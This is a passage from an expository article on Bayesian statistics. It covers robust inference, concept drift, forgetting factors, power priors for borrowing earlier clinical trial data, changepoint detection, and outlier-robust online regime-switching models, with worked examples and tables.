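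The objection applies more to some methods than others. A contamination mixture is a full model of the data, so its predictions still include the rare event. With the 5% share above, a reading beyond 20 has a probability of about 0.1%. The analyst can also put a prior on the share and learn it from the data. If that prior is a beta distribution with mean 0.05 and strength 20, the ten readings raise the expected share to about 0.07. The mixture also gives each observation a probability of being contaminated, which identifies the cases to investigate. The Huber loss and the beta-divergence provide neither an estimate of the share nor these probabilities. If the analyst fits θ robustly but predicts with the original normal density, another reading of 20 gets even less probability than before.

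Robust losses suit problems where the analyst wants to describe most of the data and has reason to think the rest are errors. Limiting the influence of unusual points can make it harder to compare models by their predictions of rare events, but it protects the comparison against a few corrupted points. *Robust Bayesian Predictive Model Selection using Bregman Divergence* (2026) scores models with the beta-divergence and proves that contaminating a share ε of the data cannot reverse a ranking if the margin between the two models on clean data exceeds 2εC, where C is a constant that depends on the models. The logarithmic score has no such bound in general.

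Raising each observation's likelihood to its own unknown power is an intermediate option between tempering and a new loss. Marusic and colleagues analyse this method with a gamma prior on the powers. Averaging over the powers turns a normal likelihood into a heavy-tailed one, close to a Student-t with one degree of freedom. They prove that separate powers, unlike a single shared one, also move the centre of the large-sample posterior. This helps if the down-weighted points are errors but introduces bias if they are not. A single batch of data is often not enough to tell whether they are errors, and it is harder to tell when data arrive in sequence, because the first readings after a real change look like outliers.

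## When the relation being learned changes over time

Suppose the mean of some quantity was 0 while an analyst collected 1,000 observations, then moved to 3 before the analyst collected 50 more. This is the simplest form of concept drift. A normal model with variance 1, fitted to all 1,050 observations, gives a posterior mean of 0.14 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The 95% credible interval, 0.08 to 0.20, contains neither the old mean nor the new one, and the 95% predictive interval contains only about 18% of new observations.

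Treating the old posterior as a prior for the 50 new observations gives the same answer. That prior has mean 0 and the weight of 1,000 observations, and it conflicts with the new data as badly as an expert's wrong guess could. Even if the new observations average exactly 3, the posterior interval does not include 3 until there are about 2.3 million of them.

### Forgetting at a constant rate

One remedy is to let old evidence fade. Before each new observation y, the analyst raises the current posterior to a power λ slightly below one, called the forgetting factor:

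new posterior ∝ (current posterior)^λ × p(y | θ)

An observation that is k steps old has been discounted k times, so its likelihood has the exponent λᵏ. The exponents 1, λ, λ², … add up to 1/(1 − λ), which is the upper limit on the posterior's effective sample size. With λ = 0.98, the limit is 50 observations.

Raising a normal posterior to the power λ leaves its mean unchanged and divides its variance by λ. Tempering helps here, unlike in the earlier prior-data conflicts, because it discounts the prior and not the new data. The table shows the example with several forgetting factors. The last column assumes that the new observations average 3.

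| λ | Memory | Posterior mean after 50 new observations | Posterior standard deviation | New observations until the 95% interval reaches 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | everything | 0.14 | 0.03 | 2.3 million |
| 0.99 | 100 | 1.19 | 0.10 | 272 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 1.91 | 0.14 | 118 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 2.77 | 0.22 | 38 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.98 | 0.32 | 15 |

Forgetting makes the estimate less precise when the relation is not changing. With λ = 0.98, the standard deviation of the estimate of a constant mean stays at 0.10 however long the series gets, while the standard deviation of an ordinary average of 1,000 observations is 0.03.

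The Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving quantity, gives nearly the same result by modeling the drift explicitly. It assumes that θ takes a random step with variance q before each observation, so it adds q to the posterior variance each time. In the normal example, a filter with q = (1 − λ)²/λ settles into the same updates as a forgetting factor of λ. A λ of 0.98 therefore suits a mean that moves by about 0.02 per observation, and the jump from 0 to 3 is about 150 times that size.

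An analyst who knows how fast θ drifts can choose λ from this formula. Otherwise, the usual approach is to compare the forecast errors that different values of λ give on past data. *Adaptive, Robust and Scalable Bayesian Filtering for Online Learning* (Duran-Martin, 2025) tried several values of q on a simulated regression whose coefficients occasionally jump. With q near zero, the filter adapted too little, and with a large q it adapted quickly but could overreact to noise.

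### One exponent for a whole earlier dataset

In clinical trials the old data usually come as a block, such as a completed trial in adults that could inform a new trial in children. The power prior, which Ibrahim and Chen proposed in 2000, gives the whole block one exponent a₀ between 0 and 1:

power prior ∝ (initial prior) × (likelihood of the old data)^a₀

The new data then get full weight. In the example, a₀ = 0.1 makes the 1,000 old observations count as 100 and gives a posterior mean of 1.0. With a₀ = 0.01, they count as 10 and the mean is 2.5. Each of several earlier studies can have its own exponent, as *Posterior Quantification of Borrowing from Multiple Historical Control Data* (2026) describes.

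The best exponent depends on how far apart the old and new distributions are. Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derives a formula for it:

a₀ = d / (2N₀D + d)

The effective number of old observations, a₀N₀, cannot exceed d/(2D), however large the old study was. Here N₀ is the number of old observations, d is the number of parameters, and D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence per observation between the old and new distributions.

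For the unit-variance normal model, D is half the squared difference between the two means, and the formula gives the prior a variance of 1/N₀ plus that squared difference. If the mean had moved from 0 to 0.2, the 1,000 old observations would be worth about 24 new ones. For the move from 0 to 3, they are worth about a tenth of one observation. The derivation assumes that the effective number is large, so this last figure means only that the old data are nearly worthless. A rough estimate of D is enough, since doubling the best exponent reduces predictive accuracy by only about 0.15 nats per parameter.

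D is unknown in practice, and a few new observations may provide little information about it. One response is to fix a₀ and report how the answer changes at other values of a₀. The normalised power prior, one of the methods in *From priors to performance* (2026), instead puts a prior on a₀ and learns it from the new data. Lee and colleagues point out that this is the same calculation as their pooled method for learning w, with the old data as the training part and the new data as the calibration part.

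In the example, the likelihood of a₀ peaks at 0.00011, the value that Reznik's formula gives, so the conflict leaves each old observation with almost no weight. Agreement has a much weaker effect. If the 50 new observations average exactly 0, like the old ones, a uniform prior on a₀ gives a posterior mean of only 0.52, barely above the prior mean of 0.5. Ten times as much data on both sides gives the same 0.52. Shen and colleagues proved the general result for a broad class of regression models: a₀ goes to zero under any difference between the datasets but does not go to one when they agree. Reznik considers it correct for a₀ to go to zero under conflict, because the effective number of old observations levels off instead of vanishing, but he considers its failure to reach one under agreement a real loss.

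#### What the US regulator asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration's draft *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drug and Biological Products* (January 2026) is not binding and prescribes no exponent. It classes the power prior with a fixed exponent as static discounting, which borrows the same amount whatever the new trial shows. Dynamic discounting, such as a mixture prior, borrows less when the old and new data disagree. The draft describes dynamic methods as better protected against prior-data conflict but harder to specify. *Comparison of Bayesian methods for extrapolation of treatment effects* (2025) likewise uses a fixed exponent as its baseline for borrowing that does not adapt to conflict.

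A company that wants to borrow earlier data has to justify their relevance, including how recent they are and whether standard care has changed since. It should simulate the trial under a range of true effects, including no effect, to see how a prior-data conflict would affect the results. It should also report the prior's effective sample size and plan analyses with stronger and weaker borrowing. The FDA's reason for discounting is that the adult results would otherwise often meet the criteria for success on their own and overwhelm the children's data, whatever those showed.

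### Inferring whether a change has happened

Constant forgetting discards old data even when they are still relevant. Changepoint models instead estimate whether a change has occurred. The best-known version, which Adams and MacKay published in 2007, tracks the run length, the number of observations since the last change. It keeps a probability for every possible run length and updates them as each observation arrives:

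1. For each run length, compute the predictive density of the new observation, using only the data in that run.
2. Multiply this density by the run length's current probability and by 1 − κ, where κ is the assumed chance of a change at any step. The result is the weight of that run continuing.
3. Compute the density of the observation under a fresh starting prior and multiply it by κ. The result is the weight of a new run.
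4. Rescale the weights to add up to one, and average the forecasts of all the runs.

The evidence for a change thus comes from comparing predictive scores, much like the running scores used to detect drift. Suppose the probability of a change at each observation is κ = 0.001 and the starting prior has mean 0 and variance 100. After 1,000 observations averaging 0, a reading of 3 raises the probability of a recent change to about 1%. A second reading of 3 raises it to 35% and a third to 98%, and the forecast is then about 2.9. A forgetting factor of 0.98 would have moved the mean only to 0.18 after the same three readings.

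Duran-Martin's thesis puts many such methods into one framework. The analyst chooses a model for the observations, a variable that describes change, and a rule for the prior that each value of this variable implies. One such variable, the run length, suits regimes that never return. Regime-switching models keep the parameters of earlier regimes and can reuse them if those regimes return. More detailed variables require more computation. The number of possible run lengths grows by one at each step, while the number of ways to mark which past observations belong to the current regime doubles. Programs therefore usually keep only the few most probable possibilities.

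Most of these methods assume either sudden changes or gradual drift. Duran-Martin's own method handles both with a single run length. If the probability that the run continues is above a threshold, the method moves the mean partway back to the starting prior and widens the posterior, doing more of both when the probability is lower. Below the threshold, it resets completely.

Duran-Martin tested his method on 31,912 hourly records of electricity demand, with a small neural network as the forecasting model. Demand changed around 7 March 2020, probably because of Covid restrictions. A run-length method with hard resets had been resetting about twice a day, but after the change it stopped resetting and adapted slowly. Duran-Martin's method and a simple filter that adds a constant variance adapted fastest, and his method had the lowest error over the whole period.

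Two other experiments qualify that result. In a simulated classification task with drift and jumps, the run-length method did better than his once it could track more than three run lengths. In a simulation with known changepoints, his method forecast best but detected far fewer changes than there were, so good forecasts are weak evidence that a method has found the true changes.

### A filter that discounts surprising observations

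A serious weakness of the changepoint method is that one bad reading can make it discard all the good data before it. Suppose a sensor fails after the 1,000 observations and gives a reading of 20. The density of this reading under the current run is so small that the probability of a change rises to almost exactly one. When the next reading is back at 0, the old run has practically no probability left, so the model infers a second change instead of returning to that run.

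Duran-Martin's robust filter limits what a single reading can do to θ. It raises the likelihood of each observation to its own power, which falls with the distance from the forecast. For the normal mean, let m and P be the mean and variance before the new observation y, and R the noise variance:

1. Compute the forecast error, e = y − m.
2. Compute the power, w = 1 / (1 + e²/(c²R)), where c is a constant that the analyst chooses.
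3. Add the observation's discounted precision to the old one: new precision = 1/P + w/R.
4. Move the mean by e × (w/R) / (new precision).

When w = 1, this is the ordinary Kalman update. The table uses R = 1, c = 2 and P = 0.02, which is equivalent to the weight of 50 earlier observations.

| Forecast error | Power w | Shift of the mean, ordinary filter | Shift of the mean, robust filter |
|---|---|---|---|
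| 1 | 0.80 | 0.020 | 0.016 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.059 | 0.018 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 0.392 | 0.004 |

Duran-Martin proves that any single observation has a bounded influence on this filter. The robust filter processes each observation once, so it takes about as much computation as the ordinary one. A variant sets w to 0 beyond a threshold and to 1 otherwise, so it ignores suspicious readings completely.

The power on the likelihood depends on the observation y, so the weighted likelihood is no longer a normal density for y. The update is an instance of generalised Bayes, and the constant c has to be tuned.

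### The first readings after a change look like outliers

The robust filter cannot distinguish a distant reading that is an error from one that starts a new regime. Suppose the mean jumps from 0 to 10, every later reading is exactly 10, both filters use a forgetting factor of 0.9, and the robust filter again has c = 2.

| Readings since the jump | Mean, ordinary filter | Mean, robust filter |
|---|---|---|
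| 1 | 1.0 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 0.7 |
| 20 | 8.8 | 2.7 |
| 30 | 9.6 | 7.3 |

If the first reading of 10 were faulty, the robust filter's shift of 0.04 would be the better response. But the mean did change, and the ordinary filter gets halfway to the new mean after 7 readings, while the robust filter takes 26. The robust filter's uncertainty is also far too low throughout the first ten readings. Its posterior standard deviation rises only from 0.32 to 0.52, while its error is still more than 9.

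A larger c shortens the delay but lets real outliers do more damage. No value of c removes the problem, because the first reading is the same whether it is an outlier or the start of a change. To tell them apart, a method has to wait for later readings and check whether they agree with the first.

### Deciding in batches

Yiu, Sánchez-Betancourt and colleagues (2026), in *Doubly Outlier-Robust Online Infinite Hidden Markov Model*, build this waiting into a regime-switching model. A hidden Markov model assumes that an unobserved regime generates each observation and that regimes follow one another with fixed probabilities. The infinite version does not fix the number of regimes in advance, so the model can return to an old regime or create a new one. In this paper, each regime has its own linear regression with normal noise.

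Yiu and colleagues first show that robust updates of the regression coefficients are not enough. The existing regimes have narrow forecasts, so an extreme reading is less probable under any of them than under a new regime with a wide prior, and the model creates a new regime for it. They prove that the reading's influence on the regime probabilities is unbounded even when its influence on the coefficients is bounded. In their tests, replacing the normal forecast with a heavy-tailed one did not prevent this either.

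Their remedy is to let the regime change only once every B observations. The model multiplies each log predictive score by the robust filter's power, adds up the results over the batch, and chooses one regime for the whole batch. With c = 2 and a noise variance of 1, a reading 20 units from the forecast would count about 200 nats against the existing regime unweighted and about 2 weighted. The other readings in the batch can outweigh 2 nats, so one outlier can no longer force a change. They prove that an outlier's joint influence on regimes and coefficients is then bounded.

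They compared the method with three online alternatives: the standard infinite model, the same model with robust coefficient updates only, and the run-length method. The table gives the root mean squared error of one-step forecasts, averaged over 100 runs.

| Data | Batched robust model | Robust updates only | Standard infinite model | Run length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated regression | 46.1 | 103.8 | 101.7 | 123.1 |
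| Electricity demand | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.80 |
| Order flow for Microsoft shares | 0.616 | 0.623 | 0.620 | 0.733 |

The paper's headline figure is a reduction in forecast error of up to 67%, but the largest reduction in these averages is 63%, against the run-length method on the simulated data. Against the standard infinite model, the reduction is 55% on the simulated data, 18% on electricity demand and under 1% on order flow, where the difference is much smaller than the variation between runs.

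The simulated data suit the method well. They have 2,500 observations, 100 inputs and three regimes that last 200 steps on average, and a random 1% of outcomes are replaced by values between −600 and 600. Both infinite models without batches created more than 30 false regimes. About 96% of the changes the batched model reported were real, compared with 55% for the standard model, and it detected over 99% of the true changes, compared with 36%. It took 3.4 steps on average to detect a change, while the standard model took 0.2. With regimes of 200 steps, that delay affects under 2% of the forecasts, but with regimes of ten steps it would affect about a third.

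On the electricity data that Duran-Martin also used, the batched model switched regime from March 2020 onward, while the two models without batches stayed mostly in one regime. So waiting for several readings can make a model more responsive to real change as well as less responsive to errors.

The order-flow data show the opposite case. Regimes there can change within minutes, and tuning selected B = 1, which turns batching off. A fourth dataset, 4,050 geological measurements from a well, tested the methods' ability to divide a series into segments. The batched model resisted spikes that made the models without batches switch back and forth rapidly.

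The analyst has to choose B before the data arrive, and Yiu and colleagues give no formula for how B trades robustness against delay. They prove their results only for linear models with normal noise, and they acknowledge that bounded influence alone does not guarantee better forecasts. A sensor stuck at a wrong value for longer than a batch would still look like a new regime, and the model could miss a real regime shorter than a batch.
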